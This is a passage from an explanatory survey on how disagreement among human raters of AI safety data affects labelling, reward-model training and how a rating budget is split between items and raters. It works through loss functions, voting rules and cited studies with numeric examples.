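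Other developers ask raters for their own views and treat disagreement as data. *Web(er) of Hate* concludes that a single label suits guidelines meant to enforce one interpretation but defeats the purpose of guidelines meant to capture a range of opinion. With this approach, the lynching-tree reply keeps its 61 "unsafe" and 35 "safe" votes, and the contraception answer is recorded as "unsafe" according to about 15% of raters. Both records are accurate, but they don't determine whether a model should give either response. If the project decides that by majority vote, the label on the lynching-tree reply depends on who is on the panel.

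Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that developers should preserve variation as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, even if it doesn't improve the model's performance. Where a single decision is unavoidable, they suggest following the courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. In the examples, a developer could withdraw the lynching-tree reply and allow the contraception answer while keeping the objections on file. The comparison with courts is useful, but the principle alone doesn't determine those decisions, which differences deserve preserving, or how much a project should spend on preserving them. Xu and colleagues concede that pluralism adds cost and that telling real differences from errors remains difficult in practice.

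The remaining position is that the people a harm would affect should count for more. Coyne argues for this from standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. People may be unable to anticipate a harm they have never faced, so giving extra weight to those who have makes the label more accurate as well as fairer. Weighting works well for the lynching-tree reply. If Black and White raters each supply half of the total weight, the unsafe share is 53%, and the reply fails.

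With the same equal weights, 46% of the vote would call the contraception answer unsafe, so it would pass. If each minority had 60% of the weight, that share would rise to 55% and the project would forbid the answer. The weights can't determine who is affected. Members of the religious group could say that the answer offends their deepest beliefs, while people who need contraception could say that a refusal endangers their health. A sensible test is to ask who would bear the consequences if the label were wrong. This test favours the Black raters in one example and the people seeking contraception in the other.

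Coyne's main recommendation is to use different procedures for different questions. In these examples, a project could ask a deliberately diverse panel, including the people most exposed, what harm a response might do and to whom. It could then use a written policy or a representative sample to decide whether a model may give the response. Objectors would have to name a harm, and others would have to consider it, but no group could impose a ban on its own. This takes two rounds of rating for disputed items, so it is practical only for a small share of a dataset.

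### Rules for adding up the votes

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. A vote counts how many people prefer each option, but not how strongly they prefer it. For example, suppose users score their satisfaction from 0 to 10, and Black users make up 20% of those who might see the lynching-tree reply.

| Response | Minority's score | Everyone else's score | Average |
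|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful reply about the tree | 1 | 7 | 5.8 |
| Sober reply | 8 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Explanation of the implant | 2 | 9 | 8.0 |
| Refusal to explain it | 8 | 3 | 3.8 |

Majority voting picks the cheerful reply, because 80% of users slightly prefer it. Averaging picks the sober one. Both rules allow the explanation of the implant. A third rule, often called maximin, picks whatever is best for the worst-off group. It also picks the sober reply, but it selects a refusal for the implant question, because the worst-off group gets a 3 under a refusal (the majority) and a 2 under an explanation (the minority). Coyne cites a similar training method, which gives priority to the groups that a model has served worst.

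With these numbers, the average gives the more defensible result in both examples, but averaging requires comparing how strongly different people feel. A rater who gives 0 to everything they dislike would have more influence than one who uses the middle of the scale. Majority voting avoids this problem because each person has one vote. Coyne adds that when there are many votes on different issues, majority rule gives losers some reason to accept the result, because they will win other votes. That reason is much weaker for a group that loses every vote on the topic that matters most to it.

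Condorcet also discovered that majority preferences among three or more options can form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though every rater is consistent. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response a single score, so its best fit is to score all three equally, which predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is two to one.

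In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that real safety ratings from a diverse group of people contradicted each other. Existing methods of combining the ratings failed to remove the contradiction and erased differences between people with different combinations of traits. The researchers suggest using measures of social welfare to see how much worse off minority groups are under each method. In the table above, that would mean reporting the minority's score of 1 beside the average of 5.8, because the average looks tolerable by itself.

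### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also involve the public before anyone rates a response. In Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative, rather than the developer, writes the principles that a language model applies. The participants never see most of the responses, so the results depend heavily on how the model interprets the principles. A principle such as "respect people's history" might or might not lead the model to reject the lynching-tree reply.

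Meta's survey of 15,000 people avoided that problem by showing the public actual responses. But its researchers chose the prompts and wrote or selected most of the responses, and Meta did not commit to following the preferences the survey measured. Coyne argues that raters have real authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer commits to following their decisions within set limits. A company that consults the public but makes the final decision itself may still learn a good deal. It should accept responsibility for the result, because otherwise it can blame its own choices on the people it consulted, a risk Coyne compares to laundering responsibility.

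## Training on ratings that disagree

A project that keeps every individual rating must still decide how to use split votes in training. Suppose a user asks what happens when someone mixes two sedatives. Response A explains the danger, and response B refuses to discuss drugs. Four of five raters prefer A and one prefers B. The project can turn these votes into training data in at least five ways, and the choice greatly affects how much higher the reward model scores A than B.

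### One split vote, five losses

Training minimizes a number called the loss. For a single vote, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to that vote. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, then under the Bradley-Terry model the loss is −ln σ(d) for a vote for A and −ln σ(−d) for a vote for B.

A majority label records only that A won, so the loss is −ln σ(d), which keeps falling as d rises, however large d already is. When d reaches 1.39, the reward model predicts that 80% of raters will pick A, which matches the votes, but training still pushes d upward with a strength of 0.2. At d = 3, the prediction is 95% and training still pushes d upward, with a strength of 0.05.

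Training separately on five votes split 4 to 1 gives a loss of −4 ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d). A soft label of 0.8 gives one fifth of that, −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d), and the slope of this loss is σ(d) − 0.8. The slope is zero when σ(d) = 0.8, so the best-fitting difference d is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39. For a vote of 3 to 2, it is ln 1.5 = 0.41. The two methods differ only in weight, because separate votes count this item five times. This doesn't matter if every item has five ratings, but if some have two and others ten, each item with ten counts five times as much as an item with two unless the project divides each item's loss by its number of ratings.

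Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose a margin that grows with agreement. If n_A of n raters chose A, the margin is:

m = |n_A − n/2| / (n/2)

The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 for 4 to 1, 0.2 for 3 to 2 and 0 for an even split. For a 4-to-1 vote favoring A, the loss becomes −ln σ(d − 0.6), where d is A's score minus B's, so A's lead must be 0.6 larger to give the same loss as without the margin. When the scores start equal, a 4-to-1 item pushes them apart with a strength of 0.65 and a 3-to-2 item with a strength of 0.55. As with the plain majority label, d has no upper limit.

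The project can also drop contested items and train only on unanimous ones. The loss for this item is then zero whatever the scores are, so d depends only on what the reward model learns from other items.

"No limit" applies to an item considered in isolation. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every item, so the last column below shows a more realistic case, in which the model learns from thousands of similar items. The column assumes that five randomly chosen raters judge each item and that 80% of the rater pool prefers the response like A each time.

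| Method | Loss for a 4-to-1 vote | Best d, 4 to 1 | Best d, 3 to 2 | Best d over many similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −ln σ(d) | No limit | No limit | 2.79 (predicts 94%) |
| Five separate votes | −4 ln σ(d) − ln σ(−d) | 1.39 | 0.41 | 1.39 (80%) |
| Soft label | −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d) | 1.39 | 0.41 | 1.39 (80%) |
| Majority label with margin | −ln σ(d − 0.6) | No limit | No limit | 3.44 (97%) |
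| Unanimous items only | 0 | Set by other items | Set by other items | 6.93 (99.9%) |

A majority of five raters picks A on 94% of these items, so the reward model learns that share. Keeping only unanimous items exaggerates the preference for A much more. All five raters choose A on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the items and B on 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so the project discards two thirds of its data and the rest favours A by 1,024 to 1.

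These differences carry over to the language model. If the model starts out equally likely to write either response, and the penalty for moving away from its starting point has a strength of 1, fully optimised training makes it favour A by 4 to 1 under soft labels and by 16 to 1 under majority labels. A developer may want that stronger preference if the policy clearly supports A and the dissenting votes were mistakes. But if the dissenters had a considered objection, the majority label overstates how widely people accept A.

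### Why single ratings can teach the same average

The same formulas provide a good argument for collecting only one rating per item. Suppose a share p of the pool prefers A, and the project asks one person at random. The loss is −ln σ(d) with probability p and −ln σ(−d) with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is:

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d)

This is the soft-label loss with p, the share in the whole pool, as the label. A soft label from five random raters also equals p on average, so it has the same expected loss. The two methods differ only in noise. When p is 0.8, the push from a single vote has a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.032 for a five-vote soft label. Averaging over five similar items with one rating each reduces the noise by the same amount. With enough similar items, a reward model therefore learns the same average from single ratings as from soft labels.

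Padmakumar and colleagues say that relying on single ratings makes preference signals noisy and poorly calibrated. They are right about the noise. Single ratings alone don't cause poor calibration, but it can arise if a large reward model trains on the data several times and memorises individual votes. A memorised vote, like a majority label, puts no limit on d, and in this example one vote in five points the wrong way.

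The argument also depends on each item going to a random member of the pool. If one rater handles all the questions about sedatives, the reward model learns that person's p. The argument further depends on having many similar items, which safety data often lack.

### What the average leaves out

A reward model that predicts the average rating correctly may still fail to identify the items raters disagree on. Zhang and colleagues' reward model had this problem even when they trained it on every individual rating in MultiPref. A project that collects several ratings per item can at least detect this failure.

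The average also hides who disagrees. If 80% of votes go to A over B, the reward model learns the same scores for A and B whether one fifth of the raters always reject A or every rater picks A 80% of the time.

Combining ratings can also lose information about how strongly people prefer a response. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide the population into user types, each with its own scores, and look for the single language model with the highest average score across types. Ordinary training doesn't find that model. Suppose 80% of raters mildly prefer A to B and pick A 70% of the time, while the other 20% pick A only 1% of the time. A's score minus B's is 0.85 for the larger group and −4.60 for the smaller one. The weighted average is −0.24, so B has the higher average score. But A gets 56% of the votes, so a reward model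 trained on those votes scores A higher.

Extra votes don't help if they are anonymous. A pool in which everyone picks A 56% of the time produces the same votes, but its average score difference is +0.25. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that with at least two responses and two user types, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many ratings each item has.

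The result assumes that raters who choose consistently have strong preferences. A rater who always picks the shorter response may care very little about length, and the −4.60 would then overstate what that person loses when the model writes a long one. The example still shows that a share of votes and an average of preferences can lead to opposite conclusions.

### What ordinary training ranks by

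In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell linked ordinary training to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Shirali and colleagues adapt the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. Given unlimited data, both methods rank a response by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset, so the top-ranked response may not have the highest average score.

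This rule can favour a compromise that nobody much wants. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally large user types score summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3% of comparisons, so ordinary training ranks it first. If the three options were instead a refusal, a vague partial answer and a full answer, training on the same numbers would lead a model to prefer the vague answer. Some users would get less information than they need, and others would still see content they think the model should have withheld.

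The ranking also depends on which alternatives the project includes. In another example with three responses, raising the share of the third one from 2% to 4% of the dataset reverses the order of the other two, although no rater has changed their mind. Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from 19 opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top choice on 136. The researchers estimated scores for political groups from survey answers, so these results don't show how often the effect would occur in preference data. A team should still check what it pairs each response with, because adding raters won't correct for an odd selection of alternatives.

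### Predicting a range of scores

The same 2023 work by Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number. A simple version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which takes the place of σ in the Bradley-Terry formula. A response that everyone finds acceptable gets a narrow range, and one that some people love and others find harmful gets a wide one. A cautious developer can then train the language model to raise the low end of the range rather than the mean.

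This method can work with ordinary anonymous comparisons, which makes it cheap, but its ranges are reliable only if its assumptions hold. A 60% vote for A fits a gap of 0.25 between the means with a combined spread of 1, and it fits a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10 equally well. The reward model can separate these cases only by comparing each response with many others and relying on the assumed bell shape. Shirali and colleagues show that most practical estimation methods can't recover the variation between user types from anonymous data, even with unlimited comparisons. A wide range is therefore a reason to have more people look at an item, but it can't be used to identify the people who object.

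### Margins for subjective items

Padmakumar and colleagues designed their margin for comparisons where one person's choice is a poor guide, either because the prompt has several good answers (as with a question about the best season) or because the two responses paraphrase each other. They thought the margin should ideally be based on several human votes per item, but considered these too expensive to add to existing datasets. Instead, they had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each training item.

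The researchers tested the result on 150 comparisons, 25 from each of six datasets. Three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the reward model's prediction. With the margin, the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer. On the two datasets that weren't in the reward model's training data, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

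This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test is small, and its target is three people's guesses about a vote that never took place. Ten votes from one language model also provide much less information than ten from different people. The researchers downloaded an existing model for comparison, but tried several learning rates for their own and kept the best, which may explain some of the gain.

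There is also a mathematical reason for doubt, because combining the margin with the original single ratings, as the researchers did, can make the reward model overestimate agreement. For example, if 80% of a pool prefers A and the margin is 0.6, the best-fitting reward difference is 1.81, which corresponds to 86% choosing A. The margin barely affects closely divided items. A team that already has several human ratings per item can instead use soft labels, which fit the observed share.

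### Separate scores for groups and individuals

Developers who want to know what a minority thinks of a response can train a reward model for each group, or a single network that takes the group as an extra input. They can also train a model to predict each rater's scores, which avoids assuming that members of a group think alike. Few raters judge enough items to train a separate reward model, so a practical version shares most of the network across raters and learns only a few numbers for each person.

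MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, is one way to train the language model using group scores. It applies the maximin rule by raising the average score of whichever group has the lowest. This protects a small group from being outvoted, but raters' comparisons of responses can't by themselves establish which group is worst off.

Suppose the majority scores an answer 2 and a refusal 0, while a minority scores the answer 1 and the refusal 2. The lowest score is 1 for the answer and 0 for the refusal, so maximin selects the answer. Subtracting 3 from both of the minority's scores wouldn't change its members' choices, because only the difference between scores affects a comparison. But the lowest score would then be −2 for the answer and −1 for the refusal, so maximin would select the refusal.

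Shirali and colleagues prove that averaging with fixed group weights is essentially the only way to combine scores that avoids this problem. A project using maximin therefore needs information beyond comparisons, such as absolute ratings or an agreed response that counts as zero for everyone. The result doesn't show that maximin is unfair. They call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

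One recommendation for a developer that wants one model for everyone is to learn a separate reward model for each user type, average their scores, and relabel the comparisons using the averages. The developer can then train on the new labels with any standard method. This uses all the data, but the developer must train an additional reward model for each type and must know the types or infer them from how the same people rated many items.

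### How much rater information a project needs

An anonymous ID that links each person's ratings lets a project learn more than the average without collecting demographic details. In the pool where everyone picks A 56% of the time, a rater asked on two separate occasions would pick it both times with probability 0.56², or 31%. In the divided pool, the figure is 39%, because most of the votes for A come from the same people. Shirali and colleagues estimate how much opinions vary by training a model on pairs of comparisons by the same rater. The two comparisons cover different items, so raters don't need to repeat any. The researchers then use the estimate to correct DPO. In a small simulation, this correction moved the language model closer to the highest average score, but it is approximate and works less well when opinions differ widely.

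The richest design they consider collects a vote from every user type on every item. This makes it possible to learn the average score exactly from the items on which all voters agree, as long as the loss divides by the number of voters. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and one picks A over B 70% of the time while the other does so 1% of the time. Both choose A on 0.7% of items and both choose B on 29.7%. The logarithm of the ratio of 0.7 to 29.7 is −3.75. Dividing by the two voters gives −1.87, which is the average of the groups' score differences, 0.85 and −4.60. The same correction would turn the 6.93 for unanimous items in the earlier table back into 1.39.

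This method discards every contested item. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three user types, no loss of this kind can use the contested items and still find the right average. A project that has paid for a vote from each group would lose much of that data, so training separate reward models is usually a better use of it.

| What the project records | What it can learn |
|---|---|
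| Anonymous votes | The share of votes for each response |
| Pairs of comparisons by the same anonymous rater | An approximate correction toward the average score |
| A vote from every user type on every item | The average score, from unanimous items only |
| Many ratings from each person or known group | Separate scores, which the project can combine as it chooses |

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous-items method on Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with simulated votes from three user types who liked long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average score on 89.6% of test pairs, and theirs on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three types agreed, so their method didn't lose any items. A real project would have to drop the pairs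 its raters disagreed on, so it would have less data and probably a smaller gain.

### An experiment on training with split ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how the handling of disagreement affects a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, scoring every response from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. The 1,761 items averaged 3.1 raters each, and raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases.

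The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and no prior safety training. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in that score from before this training. The number of labels follows from the study's design, and the last figure is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

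| Training labels | Number of labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating per item | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues highlight that training on every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that disagreement is informative and that preserving it makes models safer. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because training on every rating used about three times as many labels as majority voting and about twenty times as many as training on only the unanimous items. Part of its advantage may come from having more data.

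The rounded average also leaves one label per item, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 average to 3, as do two ratings of 3. Using every rater's score, including how strongly each person felt, therefore seems to have helped whether or not the labels showed the disagreement. With about three raters and five possible answers, raters will often all choose different ones, and a random tie-break then decides the majority label. That would explain why majority voting barely beat a single rating.

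The rating scale also affected the results. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, by 0.225 when the researchers merged the answers into three categories, and by 0.198 when they merged them into two. They removed neutral ratings from the two-category version, so it also had less data. The training method made a larger difference. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, reduced it by 0.020.

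Groups of participants rated the same kind of material differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals, and 44% higher among Black participants than among White ones. These figures compare odds, and the differences in probability are smaller. For example, if 30% of women called a response toxic, about 26% of men would.

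The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. These effects were consistent across the seven models and appeared only in the quality being rated.

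GPT-4o-mini scored every model, and its scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to how White or liberal participants would score it, so these results don't establish whose ratings are better. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time on average, but their check doesn't show whether each group would have preferred the model trained on its own ratings. Asking new participants from each group to compare the models would have answered that.

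The experiment also covers only a small part of safety. A model can become less toxic by giving bland or unhelpful answers, and these prompts don't test whether it helps with dangerous requests. The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a general knowledge test. Qwen3-14B scored 56.9% before training, 59.4% after training on every rating, 53.3% after training on majority labels and 51.4% after training on items with unanimous ratings. The other models changed less, so this isn't strong evidence that majority labels damage a model's knowledge.

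Ali and colleagues varied how they used the ratings, and Huang and colleagues did the same with helpfulness data. To test redundancy directly, researchers could train models on the same items with one, three and five ratings each, keep the number of training steps constant, and have people judge both harmful answers and needless refusals. They should also train a model on three or five times as many items with one rating each, because that would take the same number of ratings.

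## Dividing a fixed budget between more items and more raters

Published advice on dividing a rating budget ranges from one rating per item to more than a hundred, mainly because researchers have studied different goals. A division that works well for estimating an overall average can work poorly for judging single items or measuring how opinions are distributed.

### Why one rating per item is best for an average

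Take a team that wants to know how often a model's responses are unsafe. It draws N items from a large supply, collects K ratings on each, and averages them all, so its budget is B = N × K. Two kinds of chance affect the result. Some samples of items happen to be worse than others, which depends on the variance between items, V_item. Raters also disagree about the same item, which adds the variance within items, V_noise. If raters are independent, the variance of the average is:

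V_item / N + V_noise / (N × K) = (K × V_item + V_noise) / B

For a fixed budget, the random error in the estimate is lowest when each item gets one rating (K = 1). A second rating on the same item reduces only the noise from raters, while a first rating on a new item also reduces the noise from which items were sampled.

For example, a fifth of the responses might each get an "unsafe" rating from 70% of raters, and each of the others from 5%. The overall share of "unsafe" ratings is then 18%, V_item is 0.068 and V_noise is 0.080. With 3,000 ratings on 3,000 items, the estimate of that share is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. With three ratings on each of 1,000 items, it is accurate to within about 1.9 points, and the team would need nearly twice as many ratings to reach 1.4.

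Single ratings are much less useful for finding the bad responses. In this example, 22% of the responses that a lone rater flags are ones that 95% of raters would accept. The argument also assumes that more items are available. Once a team with a fixed set of 350 conversations has rated each one, it can only spend the rest of its money on second and third ratings.

### When items cost money too

An item is rarely free. Someone may have to write the prompt, check it and run the model. If an item costs as much as c ratings, each item with K ratings costs c + K, and the variance of the average for a given budget is proportional to:

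(V_item + V_noise / K) × (c + K) = c × V_item + V_noise + K × V_item + c × V_noise / K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is lowest when they are equal:

K = √((item cost / rating cost) × (V_noise / V_item))

If an expert-written prompt costs as much as eight ratings and V_noise is twice V_item, the best K is √(8 × 2), or 4. The table shows other choices of K for a budget worth 12,000 ratings.

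| Ratings per item | Cost per item, in ratings | Items | Variance of the average (best = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1,333 | 150 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,200 | 111 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 8 | 16 | 750 | 111 |
| 16 | 24 | 500 | 150 |

Using half or double the best number of raters per item raises the variance by only 11%, so rough estimates are good enough. A pilot study can provide an estimate of the ratio of variances, which equals (1 − r)/r, where r is the reliability of a single rating. For example, a reliability of one third gives a ratio of 2.

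Few of the datasets described so far come with a price per rating. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed $0.50 in their cost estimate. Community Alignment paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, so a three-minute comparison would cost $1.40 to $4.50 before any vendor's fee. If a specialist on $90 an hour spends 20 minutes on a prompt, it costs $30. With the same ratio of variances, the best K is between six and seven for raters on $28 an hour, but about four if the raters are also specialists on $90.

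At those rates, three generalists cost slightly less than one specialist ($4.20 against $4.50). If generalists are right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, so a specialist has to be right more often than that to be worth the money. A specialist will often do better on questions about weapons chemistry, where generalists are likely to share gaps in knowledge.

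### Ratings for training data

In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied this trade-off in training data. They examined when several noisy labels per item improve a trained model, assuming that each item has one correct label. According to *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), Lin, Mausam and Weld argued in 2014 that collecting more items with one label each is more valuable than relabelling the same items.

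Whether more items or more raters is the better use of the budget depends on how accurate the raters are. Wrong labels partly cancel right ones, so if raters are right with probability q, a pattern in the true labels appears in the ratings at 2q − 1 times its real strength. The number of items needed to detect a weak pattern grows with the inverse square of its strength, so each label is worth about (2q − 1)² perfect labels.

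If raters are right 80% of the time, a single label is worth 0.36 and a majority label from three raters is worth 0.63. Single labels on three different items are worth 1.08 in total, so they are a much better use of three ratings when items are free. Once an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a rating, collecting three ratings per item is the better use of the budget. If raters are right 95% of the time, an item has to cost about nine times as much as a rating before three ratings per item are better.

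This reasoning assumes that errors are random, and it is weakest for rare harms, because a team with only 40 prompts about stalking can't rate a new one instead of getting a second rating on an old one. There is little direct evidence from safety training, since Ali and colleagues didn't test what their models would have learned if the extra ratings had gone to new items.

### Ranking systems by their average score

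Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested the choice between more items and more raters on machine translation. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation and graded their severity, and a formula turned the marks into a score. The data covered 15 English-to-German systems and 13 English-to-Chinese systems on 181 documents, with three people rating each translation.

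The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing from these real ratings, then counted how often a second study agreed with the first about the direction of every significant difference between systems. Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

Rater noise also averaged out across documents in these data. On a single document, two raters' rankings of the systems had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. The correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.85 when the rankings used all the documents both had rated.

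How the project assigned the work also mattered, and changing it required no extra budget. For German, stability roughly doubled when one rater scored every system's translation of the same document, compared with assigning translations without restriction. A harsh rater then lowers every system's score instead of just one. A safety team comparing two models can do the same by giving both models' responses to a prompt to the same person.

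Riley and colleagues tested only one and two ratings per item, and their raters were experienced professionals. They warn that the advice may not apply to non-experts or to tasks with a different mix of noise.

### Simulations that favour many raters

Homan, Korn and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when the goal was instead to decide which of two models better predicts human ratings. They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets and used those distributions to simulate human ratings. Model A's answers came from the same distribution as the simulated human ratings, and model B's from a slightly distorted one, so A was better by design. They then checked whether a significance test would detect that A was better.

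The best split depended on the metric. With mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answer and the average human rating, moving money from items to raters helped until each item had around 100 ratings. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings. When the researchers instead counted the items on which each model came closer, adding items worked better than adding raters. They conclude that for many common metrics even five to ten ratings per item are too few.

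An example shows why measuring absolute error requires so many raters. Suppose model A always predicts the true average rating, model B always predicts half a point too high, and a single rater typically differs from the true average by one point. A's real error is zero, but rater noise makes it look much larger.

| Ratings per item | Items | A's absolute error | B's absolute error | Gap divided by its standard error |
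|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 4.8 |
| 25 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 6.6 |

With one rating per item, noise hides most of the difference between the models. Both rows use 500 ratings, and the second gives stronger evidence despite having so few items.

Comparing the models by squared error removes this advantage, because noise adds the same amount to both models' squared errors. These are 1.00 and 1.25 with one rating per item, and 0.04 and 0.29 with 25. In both designs the gap is 0.25, which is 5.6 times its standard error. A team that uses squared error can therefore choose the 500 items and cover many more situations. If B's mistakes vary from item to item, having more items also makes the estimate of the gap more precise.

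The simulated models, like the people, gave K answers to each item. Some of the benefit of a larger K therefore came from extra model answers, which a real team can generate for almost nothing.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to ratings with separate categories. They compared two metrics. Accuracy is how often a model matches the most common human answer, and total variation is how far the model's spread of answers is from the human one. If 60% of human ratings and 80% of a model's answers are "unsafe", the total variation is 0.2. The table gives the smallest budget at which each metric detected the better model, and the K that gave the clearest result. Dividing the budget by K gives the number of items.

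| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings, K | Items | Total variation: ratings, K | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, K = 1 | 2,500 | 1,000, K = 120 | about 8 |
| DICES chatbot conversations | 1,000, K = 1 | 1,000 | 500, K = 80 | about 6 |
| D3code offensive posts | 2,500, K = 2 | 1,250 | 1,000, K = 140 | about 7 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250, K = 1 | 250 | 250, K = 40 | about 6 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500, K = 100 | 5 | 250, K = 240 | about 1 |

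Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that matching the majority calls for more items, while capturing the range of opinion calls for more raters. They add that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if a project divides them well between items and raters.

The last column makes that advice hard to follow literally, because a safety benchmark with eight items can't cover even the main types of harm. The simulation treats all items as draws from one distribution, so it doesn't penalise a test set for leaving out self-harm or weapons. The listed K is also the one with the lowest p-value, and a smaller K may have passed the test too.

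Other results in the same study favour smaller panels. The confidence interval for total variation was narrowest with five to eight ratings per item on four of the five datasets, and with one on the fifth. In one simulation with 2,500 ratings of the toxic comments, total variation ranked the better model first 86% of the time with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Pandita and colleagues didn't check their recommendations on newly collected ratings because their laboratory couldn't afford it.

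### When the same people rate many items

Both simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave each one. In the DICES data, where every rater judged every conversation, tracking raters raised the best K for mean absolute error from 40 to 100 on a budget of 1,000 ratings. In the toxicity data, where the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch, it raised the budget needed for accuracy from 500 ratings to 2,500, although one rating per item was still best.

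These figures apply when the researchers distorted 30% of the worse model's answers. When they distorted 20%, accuracy could not separate the models on DICES even with 50,000 ratings. The exact values of K are somewhat uncertain because the researchers tried none above 100. The toxicity data also have only five ratings per comment, so a simulated panel of 20 raters repeats the same few answers.

The variance formula explains why tracking raters matters. If the same K people rate every item, and V_rater is the variance in how strict they are overall, the variance of the average becomes:

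K × V_item / B + V_rater / K + V_noise / B

Adding items can't reduce the middle term, so one rating per item is no longer always best. The best K is √(B × V_rater / V_item). If V_rater is a tenth of V_item, the best K is 10 raters for a budget of 1,000 ratings and about 32 for a budget of 10,000.

A project can avoid this by using a larger pool. If 100 people each rate ten different items, the middle term is V_rater / 100, as low as if all 100 rated the same ten items, but the project covers 1,000 items with the same number of ratings. Part of the need for many raters can therefore be met by having many people in the pool, without having them all judge the same items.

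### Spreading ratings evenly

Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, measured how much each additional rater's label adds, using conversations in which three people had labelled the emotion in each remark. They first predicted one rater's label from the other raters' labels for the same remark. In two of their three main datasets, knowing one other label multiplied the typical probability given to the correct label by about 1.8, and knowing a second multiplied it by only about 1.2. In the third dataset, the factors were 1.20 and 1.07.

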